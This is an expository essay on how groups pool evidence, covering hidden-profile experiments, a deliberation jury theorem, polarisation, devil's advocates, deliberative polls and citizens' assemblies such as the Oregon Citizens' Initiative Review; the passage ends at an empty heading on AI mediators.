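"Truth wins" doesn't help when nobody starts with the right answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who all know the same two pieces of evidence against a suspect. Each also knows a different piece in the suspect's favour. Individually, each person has two pieces against the suspect and one in favour, and would convict. Together they have three in favour and two against, so sharing everything would reverse the decision. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

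*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether group members share everything they know. Students read about three candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one bad one. Together, the members of each of these groups still had every fact about every candidate.

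Collins reports in *Group decision making* that groups in which everyone had read everything chose candidate A 83% of the time. The other groups rarely chose A, and usually picked whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Memory tests before and after the discussion indicated that it tended to preserve members' distorted impressions of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus explain this with the same arithmetic as "truth wins". If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all five members of a group know will come up 83% of the time, while a fact that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. Discussion therefore consists mostly of what everybody already knew. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they prefer, and a hidden profile leads most of them to prefer the wrong one.

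People also give more weight to information that fits their existing preference. Experiments suggest that this bias alone would make almost half of groups fail, even if members shared every relevant fact.

The pattern is common across studies. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the key facts were unshared than when everyone had them all. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the time on what everyone already knew. Paying people to decide well didn't help much. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for choosing the best candidate and told them exactly how much each characteristic was worth, but the groups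 still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Members' beliefs about the task may matter more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they could only make a judgement. Groups that thought the case had a provable solution were more likely to find the culprit when the vital clues were unshared. This is presumably because people who expect a proof keep looking for missing evidence, rather than stopping when they agree, as they would on a matter of opinion.

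These experiments exaggerate the danger for juries in one respect. The researchers arranged the facts so that what everyone knew pointed the wrong way, and nobody knows how often this happens by chance. Jurors also all hear the same evidence, though they may remember different parts of it. The problem is more serious for a committee whose members have read different documents.

#### A jury theorem for discussion

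Bauer and Haret's three-person example, in which a correct majority talked itself into a unanimous mistake, raises the question of how often this would happen. Their main result is a jury theorem for large groups that deliberate. In their model, each person finds the same number of pieces of evidence at random and supports the option that most of those pieces favour. After each vote, everyone on the losing side reveals all their evidence for their own option. Everyone then recounts the evidence and votes again, until nobody has anything to add.

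Suppose 60 of 100 pieces of evidence favour the better option and 40 favour the worse. The table shows what the theorem predicts for a very large group. It uses odd numbers so that nobody's first count is a tie, and leaves out 65 and 67 because the theorem gives no answer for them.

| Pieces each person finds | First vote | After the losing side speaks | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Right | Wrong, and unanimous | Wrong |
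| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 to 79 | Right | Right | Right |
| 81 or more | Right, and unanimous | No discussion | Right |

The first vote favours the better option because of Condorcet's theorem. But in a large group, the people who voted for the worse option together hold all 40 pieces of evidence for it, and they reveal every one. Each of the others found only 39 pieces in total, so none of them can have more than 39 for the better option, and they all change sides. The group is now unanimous, so nobody is left to object, and most of the evidence for the better option never comes out.

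If people found more evidence at the start, a few will still have more than 40 pieces for the better option. They don't change sides, and because they are now in the minority, they reveal what they know. The group then hears all 60 pieces and returns to the right answer.

This recovery depends on the group being enormous. Someone who finds 51 pieces will have about 31 for the better option on average. Far fewer than one person in a thousand would have more than 40, so a group of ordinary size would probably include no one with that many. Bauer and Haret think the top row, where people know little and deliberation fails, is perhaps the most realistic.

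They also varied how easy each side's evidence was to find. When people started with little evidence, groups did better if evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find. Its supporters then began in the minority, so they were the ones who spoke, and the evidence they revealed was usually enough to win. A good spread of evidence across the group therefore helps only if the people who hold it have a reason to share it.

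The model is too simple for its thresholds to be applied to any actual jury. It assumes that everybody is honest, all evidence counts equally and the winning side never speaks, whereas in real discussions the majority does most of the talking. But its explanation of the failure, that people stop producing evidence once they agree, is plausible. Bauer and Haret conclude that a procedure should allow as many rounds of reply as people want, instead of stopping after the first objection.

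### How groups magnify a shared leaning

Hidden profiles can also make a group more confident in a view that most of its members already hold. Stasser and Titus describe three people who each know five points for an option and four against it. They all know the same points, except that each knows one favourable point the others don't. They start out slightly in favour, but after sharing everything they have seven points for and four against, and are strongly in favour. This is group polarisation, and it is reasonable here because the members have learned that the case is stronger than they thought.

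Moving toward a group's view is less reasonable when its members have all drawn on the same side of the argument. In an experiment published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this with small groups of residents from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group met only with people from its own city and discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder residents became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in the views they gave privately afterwards. Members of each group also came to agree with each other more.

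None of these questions had a known right answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy directly. But residents of the two cities moved in opposite directions, so on any question that has a right answer, at least one city must have moved away from it. The groups in Buenos Aires also moved apart, yet their average improved, probably because they were random mixtures of people whose mistakes went in different directions. Residents of a single Colorado city leaned the same way from the start, so more groups there would only have repeated the same shift. Deliberative polls try to avoid this by using random samples and trained moderators.

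#### Damage awards

Juries that award money show a similar shift. In 2000, Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a large study of mock juries that decided how much a company should pay in punitive damages, which punish the company rather than compensate the victim. Each juror wrote down an amount before the discussion. The jury's award was usually higher than the median of its members' amounts, and sometimes matched the highest. Awards in the same case also varied more from jury to jury than the jurors' median amounts had.

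These groups did much worse than the ones that estimated heights and quantities, partly because it's harder to demonstrate that an award is correct. Jurors may agree that a company behaved very badly, but nobody can show that it should pay $2 million rather than $10 million. Schkade and colleagues suggest that the side arguing for a higher award has a built-in advantage, since it's easier to argue for a harsher punishment than for a lighter one. In mock criminal juries, the standard of proof gives the side arguing for acquittal a similar advantage.

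Discussion made juries' awards in the same case vary more, which is more clearly a fault than making them higher. Nobody knows the correct amount, so a higher award isn't necessarily worse, but if one jury awards five times as much as another in the same case, at least one of them is wrong.

#### When a group is more biased than its members

In 1996, Kerr, MacCoun and the psychologist Geoffrey Kramer used decision schemes to examine whether groups are generally more or less biased than individuals. They concluded that the answer depends on the scheme, the size of the group, and how strong the bias and the rest of the evidence are.

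To see why, suppose hostile newspaper coverage, which jurors should ignore, makes each juror 20 percentage points more likely to favour conviction. The table shows the effect on juries of five that decide by majority.

| Evidence in court | Individual jurors for conviction, without and with the coverage | Juries that convict, without and with the coverage | Effect on juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% and 25% | 0.1% and 10% | 10 points |
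| Balanced | 40% and 60% | 32% and 68% | 37 points |
| Strong | 75% and 95% | 90% and 99.9% | 10 points |

A majority vote nearly doubles the effect of the coverage when the evidence is balanced, but halves it when the evidence is strong or weak, because most juries would then reach the same verdict with or without the coverage. Juries are therefore most likely to magnify a bias when the verdict is most in doubt.

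Groups can protect their members from a mistake if somebody can demonstrate that it is one, but otherwise they are likely to make it worse. Suppose a misleading argument cuts the share of people who get a question right from 50% to 30%. Under majority rule, the accuracy of five-person groups falls from 50% to 16%. If one correct member is enough for the group to get the answer right, accuracy falls only from 97% to 83%.

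### Does it help to appoint an opponent?

Many of these failures happen because nobody speaks for the other side. In Bauer and Haret's model, the group ends up wrong because it becomes unanimous while evidence for the better option is still private. Someone whose job was to keep presenting that evidence would prevent this. Groups usually create such a role by appointing a devil's advocate, who has to argue against whatever the group prefers.

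The evidence for appointing a devil's advocate is moderately encouraging. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the same study, the benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong choice, which is when a group needs help most.

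Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, compared free discussion with a procedure that had members act as advocates. The advocates brought up more of the facts that everyone knew and more of those that only one person knew. This deals with the first cause of hidden profiles, that facts never come up, but not the second, that people discount facts which don't fit their preference.

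#### Sincere dissent

An appointed critic may be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups with one sincere dissenter to groups in which one person played devil's advocate. Members who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas. The experiment measured the quality of people's thinking, not whether they reached a correct answer, so it doesn't show that sincere dissent makes groups more accurate.

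In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues measured accuracy by asking 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates in a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members initially disagreed succeeded significantly more often, and more often still if one member already preferred the right candidate.

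Decision schemes would predict the last result, since a group with a correct member has someone who can persuade the others. More surprisingly, disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Three members who prefer the same candidate can finish at once, but if they prefer different ones, they can't settle the choice just by voting. They have to compare reasons, and the missing facts may come out. This suggests choosing people who already disagree, where possible, instead of telling one of them to pretend to disagree.

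Sincere disagreement also carries information that assigned disagreement does not. If a colleague who has read the same documents disagrees with you, that is some evidence that you have missed something. A devil's advocate would have objected whatever the documents said, so you can judge the objection only by its argument. The same applies to lawyers, and to AI debaters when an experimenter assigns their answers.

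This matters less when people can check the argument for themselves. The students in Paris changed their minds after reading a few printed lines from a stranger, because they could see that the reasoning was correct. When people can't follow the argument, they have to rely on who believes what. They may have done so on the hard problems in Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiment, where the advisers' reasons made almost no difference.

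## Do deliberative polls make people better informed?

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. Participants usually finish knowing more of the facts that the organisers test. It is much harder to show that their new opinions are better.

### How the method works

Each step is meant to prevent a particular failure:

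| Step | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Organisers draw a random sample and survey it before anyone sees the materials | Only enthusiasts take part, or nobody knows what people thought beforehand |
| People with opposing views check the briefing materials, which argue for and against each proposal | Participants hear only one side |
| Organisers assign participants at random to groups of about 10 to 20 | People talk only to those who already agree with them |
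| Trained moderators keep their own views to themselves and raise any argument the group has missed | A few people dominate, or important arguments never come up |
| Each group agrees on questions for a panel of competing experts or politicians | Nobody in the group knows the answer, or a mistake goes unchallenged |
| Participants answer the first survey again, in confidence and without a group vote | People go along with the majority |
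| A control group answers both surveys but takes no part in the event | Events in the news change everyone's opinions |

The people who attend a deliberative poll are never quite a random sample, because they have to give up a weekend. The first such poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in 1994 and had no control group. Interviewers questioned 869 people, of whom about 300 came. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) found that these participants held much the same opinions as those who stayed at home, but on five of eight factual questions they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

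### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger event called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

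Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer together on 22 of these. Some of the largest changes were within a single party:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
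| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The parties sometimes moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. Democrats' opposition to admitting fewer refugees rose from 58% to 75%, and Republicans' opposition rose by more. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group barely changed.

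Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards each other on all 26 proposals, and on every proposal they moved significantly more than the control group did. The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence than the movement alone, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, and even careless answers would produce some movement in both groups.

These are changes in opinions and feelings, not gains in accuracy, and the article leaves its knowledge results to an appendix.

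#### Ten months later

Most of the change in policy opinions did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. On this score, participants had moved much of the way back to where they began by July 2020, and there was no clear lasting effect compared with the control group.

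Fishkin and colleagues reply that a government consulting the public needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that memories naturally fade afterwards. This is a fair defence of the poll as a source of advice, but it is less reassuring about what participants learned, since people who had really understood a new argument might be expected to remember it, even through an election campaign.

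Knowledge followed a different pattern. The surveys asked which party controlled the House of Representatives and which controlled the Senate, which the weekend's discussions did not cover. Participants did no better on these questions immediately afterwards, but they had improved by July 2020. Fishkin and colleagues think the event made people more interested in politics, so they kept learning on their own. Participants also reported following the election campaign more closely than the control group did. Something similar may have happened in Manchester, where general political knowledge had not risen by the end of the weekend but had risen ten months later.

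Shortly before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The difference from what the researchers' model predicted was concentrated among people who started with moderate or slightly liberal policy views.

### What participants learn

The Manchester poll gives a clearer picture of learning, because Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell published the result for every question. All eight questions were true-or-false statements, and "don't know" counted as wrong. The researchers later dropped a political question about the electoral register because it was effectively a trick question.

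| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Does Britain have the largest prison population in Western Europe? | 50% | 80% |
| Does Britain have more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined? | 20% | 58% |
| Can a jury try a case in a local magistrates' court? | 58% | 68% |
| Can British courts sentence a murderer to death? | 85% | 80% |
| Average of these four legal questions | 53% | 71% |
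| Average of three questions on British politics | 50% | 49% |

Participants gained an average of 18 percentage points on the legal questions, which is a large gain for one weekend and a few weeks' preparation. Some of it could have come from guessing, since a participant who switched from "don't know" to a guess would be right half the time. But if participants had only become more willing to guess, their scores on the political questions should have risen too, and they did not. This comparison is a rough substitute for the missing control group, and it suggests that participants learned about crime and punishment.

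However, nearly all the improvement came from two questions about how many people Britain imprisons. Participants did slightly worse on the death penalty.

Opinions changed as well. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, while support for the death penalty barely changed. Shifts in opinion are typical of deliberative polls. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes changed significantly across nine national polls.

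To justify the method, organisers need to show that learning caused such changes. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell found that, on four of five topics, participants who answered all seven remaining questions correctly at the end had shifted further than those who answered none correctly, by 7% to 10% of the opinion scale. They deliberately compared people by final knowledge rather than by measured improvement, because someone who starts with six correct answers out of seven can gain only one more, however much they learn. They argue that people who know the most at the end have usually learned the most. That may be true, but the same result would appear if people who were already knowledgeable were more responsive to arguments.

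### Does the discussion do the work?

In the weeks before a deliberative poll, participants read the briefing, follow the news and talk to their families, so they might learn just as much without attending the weekend event. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) tested this with an experiment inside a poll in New Haven, Connecticut.

The poll covered two local issues, whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. All 133 participants received briefing materials on both. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and the other half to discuss tax sharing. Everyone answered the survey again at midday, before switching topics, so the two halves had had the same preparation but had discussed different issues. The table shows how much their knowledge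 had improved since the first interview, in percentage points.

| Questions about | Groups that had discussed the airport | Groups that had discussed tax sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The airport | +16 | +9 |
| Tax sharing | +6 | +40 |
| The region in general | +19 | +20 |

On tax sharing, the morning session added about 34 points to what people had learned from preparing. Opinions followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups that discussed tax sharing in the morning moved 0.31 away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. The other groups had not moved by midday, but moved 0.32 after they discussed it too.

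The session made much less difference to views on the airport. Groups that had discussed it moved 0.17 towards closing the airport to commercial flights, and groups that had not discussed it moved 0.09, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think people had already heard most of the arguments. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

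Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment in their article on America in One Room as evidence that information alone produces little or no change of opinion. That is a fair summary of the tax-sharing result but not of the airport result, since Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on the airport issue happened before the weekend. People also learned some facts about each issue without discussing it at the event.

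The experiment also can't show that talking to other citizens caused the gains. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and participants may have learned mostly from the experts. The improvement in general knowledge could likewise have come from the briefing or from either discussion. The test had only two questions on each issue, so if the panel happened to answer one of them, that alone could account for much of the gain.

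### Polarisation and domination in moderated groups

If discussion matters, it could also do harm. Luskin, Fishkin and two other researchers looked for this in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues) treats each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gives 2,601 cases, and measures three things:

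- Polarisation occurred in 45% of cases.
- Homogenisation, when members' opinions become more alike, occurred in 59.5% of cases, but the average effect was tiny.
- Domination, when a group moves towards the opinions that its men, its better-educated members or its richer members held at the start, occurred in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the measure.

On average, each participant's position on an issue moved by a fifth of the scale, but there was no general drift towards extremes or towards the views of the better-off. The domination measure covers only where opinions ended up, so some participants could still have done most of the talking.

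The like-minded groups in the Colorado experiment did polarise, probably because their members mostly had arguments for the same side and may have wanted to show they belonged. In a deliberative poll, random assignment puts people who disagree in the same group, and the briefing materials supply arguments nobody there would have thought of. Luskin and colleagues also stress that participants do not have to reach a decision or reveal which policy they prefer, which removes much of the pressure to agree. But they acknowledge that little systematic evidence shows how much each feature matters.

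Most of this research comes from the people who developed the method. One exception is *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019), which uses a new measure of persuasion within small groups to analyse a large randomised experiment.

#### What an even split can hide

Luskin and colleagues argue that the absence of polarisation suggests people were weighing the merits. They expect social pressure to make most groups more extreme, and honest reflection to make about half of them more extreme and half more moderate. Their argument assumes that everyday life makes people's opinions too extreme about as often as too moderate. Nobody can check this, because nobody can observe what a person would think with unlimited information and time.

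Another problem is that the Manchester groups nearly always moved in the same direction as each other on a given topic. Across five topics, the 20 groups moved towards their nearer extreme 46% of the time, but this varied widely by topic. All 20 became more extreme in their support for tackling the social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools, while none did on giving the police more power and only two did on punishment.

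Pressure within each group would not move separate groups in the same direction, so they were probably responding to something they shared, such as the briefing booklet, the expert panels or arguments that most people find convincing. This is good evidence against group pressure as the main cause. But a slanted briefing would produce the same pattern, so an even split across many topics cannot show that people moved towards better-supported opinions.

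### Who chooses the facts?

The organisers of a deliberative poll decide what participants read and which facts the test covers. In Manchester, *The Independent*, a newspaper that co-sponsored the event, drafted the briefing materials. The two facts participants learned best, about Britain's large numbers of prisoners and life sentences, help the case against prison more than the case for it. The test included nothing that would clearly help the other side, such as how many burglaries a persistent burglar commits in a year. A participant could therefore score better while getting a less balanced picture of the issue.

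The organisers also have a stake in the method's success. "Deliberative Polling" is a registered trademark, and when Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell published their results, fees from the trademark helped fund research at the centre where Fishkin and Luskin worked. They say the trademark exists to maintain standards.

The reply to the charge of bias is partly about procedure. For America in One Room, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the briefing materials, and groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The results also don't suggest a general political slant, since participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics, though there could still be a slant on a particular topic.

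Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell also point to eight regional American polls on electricity, which had different participants and partly different experts but produced broadly the same results. One unusually persuasive speaker could not explain that similarity. But electric utilities sponsored all eight polls, and the questionnaires were almost identical, so the polls could share a bias.

The lack of ground truth is a harder problem, because most of the questions in these polls are partly about values. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell claim only that participants end up closer to being ideal citizens than they were before. Facts can matter even when a question has no correct answer. Someone who wants to reduce crime as cheaply as possible has a reason to reconsider prison after learning how much it costs, although someone who thinks criminals deserve prison may not. Better knowledge can therefore improve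 a person's decision by their own standards, if the facts are accurate and no important ones are missing. Organisers could make their tests more convincing by letting advocates on each side write half the questions.

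## How well do citizens' assemblies weigh competing evidence?

A citizens' assembly usually sits for longer than a deliberative poll, and its members must settle on written recommendations instead of filling in private questionnaires. Unlike jurors, they can often ask for more witnesses, and they write down their reasons, which others can check.

The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review is easier to test than most assemblies, whose recommendations mix facts with values. Opposing campaigns argue before a small, randomly selected panel, which then writes a page of factual findings and arguments for voters.

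### How evidence reaches an Oregon panel

Oregon's citizens can put proposed laws, known as ballot measures, to a public vote. In 2009 the state legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review to help voters understand these measures. A panel of about 20 to 24 registered voters, selected to resemble the electorate, spends four or five days on one measure and writes a statement about it. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to voters before the election.

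*Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, describes how the 2012 panels worked. Members heard both campaigns on Tuesday, questioned witnesses on Wednesday, heard the campaigns again on Thursday and spent the rest of the week writing. The non-profit Healthy Democracy chose the advocates and worked with them to list possible witnesses. The panel then picked witnesses from the list according to what it still needed to know.

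Members therefore had some control over the evidence, but could choose only among people whom the organisers or the campaigns had suggested. Healthy Democracy also raised the money, and the Oregon Legislature recorded that the review received nothing from the state's general fund. Most panel members were very satisfied that the staff were neutral. This suggests that the staff behaved fairly in the room, but members could hardly have noticed if the organisers had left out a witness they had never heard of.

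*Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) reports that in 2014 the organisers shortened the reviews from five days to four and dropped most of the neutral witnesses. Instead of writing their findings from scratch, panels started from a list of claims drafted mostly by the campaigns. Advocates from both sides now sat together and could answer each other immediately, which probably helped members compare their arguments.

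Losing the neutral witnesses probably made the panels' job harder. These witnesses had confirmed or debunked the campaigns' claims, and sometimes explained that nobody could predict a measure's effects precisely. The share of members who felt they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision fell from 90% in 2010 to 79% in 2012 and 71% in 2014, though the issues in 2014 were also more complex.

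In 2014, the organisers assigned members at random to write the arguments for one side, which also seems to have been an improvement. Previously, members had written for whichever side they supported. Observers thought that after the change, members worried less about beating the other group and more about what voters needed to know. Random assignment also protects an unpopular side. In 2010, only three of the 24 members supported a measure to lengthen prison sentences, so under the old rule those three had to make the whole case for it.

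### Are the panels' statements accurate?

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards checked each claim in the first nine statements against the measure's text, the evidence the panel had heard and other public information. The table shows the share of sentences without a problem, the panel's vote and the election result.

| Measure | Panel's vote | Election result | Sentences without a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
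| Longer sentences, 2010 | 21–3 against | 57% for | 100% |
| Medical marijuana, 2010 | 13–11 for | 56% against | 100% |
| Corporate tax refunds, 2012 | 19–5 for | 60% for | 100% |
| Private casinos, 2012 | 17–7 against | 71% against | 96.6% |
| Ban on genetically modified crops, Jackson County, 2014 | 14–6 for (not published) | 66% for | 97.5% |
| Open primaries, 2014 | 14–5 against | 68% against | 100% |
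| Labels on genetically modified food, Oregon, 2014 | 11–9 against | 51% against | 91.3% |
| Labels on genetically modified food, Colorado, 2014 | 11–9 for | 66% against | 100% |
| City pensions, Phoenix, 2014 | 11–8 against (not published) | 57% against | 96.9% |

The average was 98%, which is impressive for people who had just met and had less than a week, but some of the mistakes mattered. The casino statement said that the state lottery would get 25 cents of every dollar of revenue. The measure gave the state 25 cents and the lottery 80% of that, or 20 cents. The Oregon labelling statement wrongly told voters that the measure would require labels on food that was not genetically modified. It also listed an opinion, that "we should label" modified salmon, as a finding.

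Statements from 2014 averaged 97.1%, compared with 99.2% for earlier ones. This fits the idea that neutral witnesses help, but there were only nine statements, and three of the five from 2014 were about genetically modified food. The Oregon labelling panel also had a confusing agenda and too little time to write.

A statement can score highly without giving a fair picture. The 2010 statement on sentencing, reproduced in The Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), scored 100% even though its case for the measure included the claim that statistics show mandatory sentences reduce violent crime, which researchers dispute. The casino panel's first finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term effects of private casinos. This may well be true, but it risks false balance because it leaves out how many economists took each side.

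The checkers can also miss things. When Knobloch and colleagues assessed the 2012 statements, they found nothing worse than an ambiguous sentence. The error about the lottery emerged only in the later evaluation. An independent check would be worth having, because much the same team carried out both checks and Gastil had himself proposed a review of this kind in 2000.

The panels' votes are less informative to voters than their findings. The Oregon and Colorado panels considered similar labelling proposals and heard some of the same advocates, but one voted 11–9 against and the other 11–9 for. Either panel would have tied if one member of its majority had switched sides.

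### Do voters learn from the statements?

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 reviews in five states. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly chose which voters would see the panel's statement, then asked everyone whether factual claims about the measure were true. In all, 10,872 voters judged 82 claims.

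Voters who had read the statement were more accurate on 12 of the 13 measures, but the size of the gain is less clear. Voters who hadn't seen the statement gave the right answer 44% of the time. Gastil and colleagues put the figure for readers at about 60%, but they also describe the gain as about 10 percentage points, or 23%, which implies 54%. Wrong answers fell by about 8 points, or 27%, which implies a drop from 30% to 22%. If the gain was about 10 points, the share of people who didn't know barely changed, so the net effect was mainly to replace wrong answers with right ones.

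The statement also did better than the official voter guide, which state officials usually write. On the measures where the researchers could compare them, people who read only the panel's statement were right 50% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide. Adding the statement to the guide raised accuracy from 49% to 60% on a slightly different set of measures.

Of the 69 individual claims with enough data, reading the statement significantly improved accuracy on 33, made no clear difference on 33 and reduced it on three. If the statements had no effect, chance alone would produce one or two such reductions. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 21 improvements and no reductions remained significant.

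Only the first measure, on sentencing, showed no improvement. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) had reported that reading a 2010 statement affected voters' knowledge and how they intended to vote. The two analyses may have scored knowledge differently, but a statement can also change votes without making voters much better informed.

#### Raw arguments or a panel's summary?

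In one of the experiments, run in 2012, Knobloch and colleagues divided 400 voters into four groups. One read the paid arguments for and against the measure on corporate tax refunds, one read the official explanation and cost estimate, one read the panel's statement, and one read nothing. Readers of the panel's statement gave about twice as many correct answers as those who read nothing. On a measure that also counted confidence in correct answers, they scored more than twice as high as any other group, including those who read both campaigns' arguments.

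This suggests that opposing arguments are more useful to voters after a panel has questioned the people making them and sorted out the facts. However, the tests favour the panel. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) note in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* that the questions covered a limited number of facts that appeared in the statements. People who read a page containing the answers should do better than people who read a different page. The experiments therefore show that voters absorb and believe what a panel tells them, which is valuable if the panel is right. They do not show whether readers understand the whole issue better or how long they remember what they read.

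#### Across party lines

Gastil and colleagues found no sign that voters accept a panel's findings only when these suit their party, and Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. In an earlier analysis, from 2020, Kristinn Már Ársælsson and Gastil found that people who started with less accurate beliefs gained more. If they had been defending those beliefs, one would expect them to have gained less.

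But most of these questions did not divide voters much by party. On a scale from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right), Democrats who had not read a statement averaged 0.18 and Republicans 0.13. Gastil and colleagues expect the method to work best before mistaken beliefs harden into ideology. Their results are less informative about whether a panel could correct voters when the parties already disagree about the facts.

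Other differences between readers were also small. Ársælsson and Gastil found no significant difference in gains by sex, age, education or interest in politics. White readers gained slightly more than Asian, black and Hispanic readers. Reading the statement raised the share of confident, correct answers by about 10 points among white voters and 7 among Hispanic voters. Neither prior knowledge nor faith in public discussion explained the gap.

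Voters seem able to learn from the panels without trusting them much. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* found that voters were on average unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them, but that how much voters learned depended little on their trust. One result suggested that voters trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both campaigns, much as hearing opposing experts can make jurors sceptical of both.

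The gains also depend on voters seeing a statement. About 36% of Oregon voters read one in 2014. According to News From The States (2026), no initiative qualified for the November 2026 ballot, for the first time since 1966, so there was none for a panel to review.

### Do members become better judges of evidence?

Learning about one measure does not necessarily make people better at weighing evidence. In a study of an assembly-like group connected to a real political decision, participants tended to choose news articles that agreed with their existing views. Their opinions changed during the discussions, but taking part did not measurably reduce this bias, which was stronger among people with more extreme opinions.

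Oregon's panels may have found it easier to give both sides a fair hearing, because at least half the members of each 2012 panel said they had started out undecided. An assembly would need to work harder at this on a subject where most people have already taken sides.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 100 studies by Theuwis, Van Ham and Jacobs found that new forms of public participation consistently moved participants towards more pro-democratic attitudes. That may be a good reason to use them, but participants can gain faith in democracy whether or not they reach the right conclusion.

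### Who steers a national assembly?

Organisers have more opportunities to influence a national assembly, because the subject is broader and members need more help. In the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, for example, 150 people drawn by lot met between October 2019 and June 2020 to consider how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had set up the convention after the yellow-vest protests, which began over rising fuel taxes. A governance committee planned the sessions and the programme of speakers, and specialists and lawyers helped members turn their ideas into 149 proposals.

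The question partly shaped the outcome, because members had to decide how to meet the target, not whether it was worth the cost. They heard from businesses and unions as well as scientists, but the convention had no equivalent of Oregon's two campaign teams, each with a reason to attack the other's evidence.

Still, the members did not simply adopt what experts preferred. They did not recommend raising the carbon tax, which many economists consider one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. They also voted down a proposal from within the convention for a 28-hour working week. The economist Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded in 2022 that the organisers and experts significantly influenced the members but left them free to choose.

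The members' freedom to choose does not show that they weighed the evidence well. They may have left out the carbon tax because they considered the economists' case and judged the tax unfair to poorer households, or because they wanted to avoid a subject that had recently caused riots. To measure how much the witnesses influenced members, researchers would need to give several assemblies the same question and vary the speakers at random. Nobody appears to have done this with a national assembly.

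### AI mediators and the difference between agreement and accuracy

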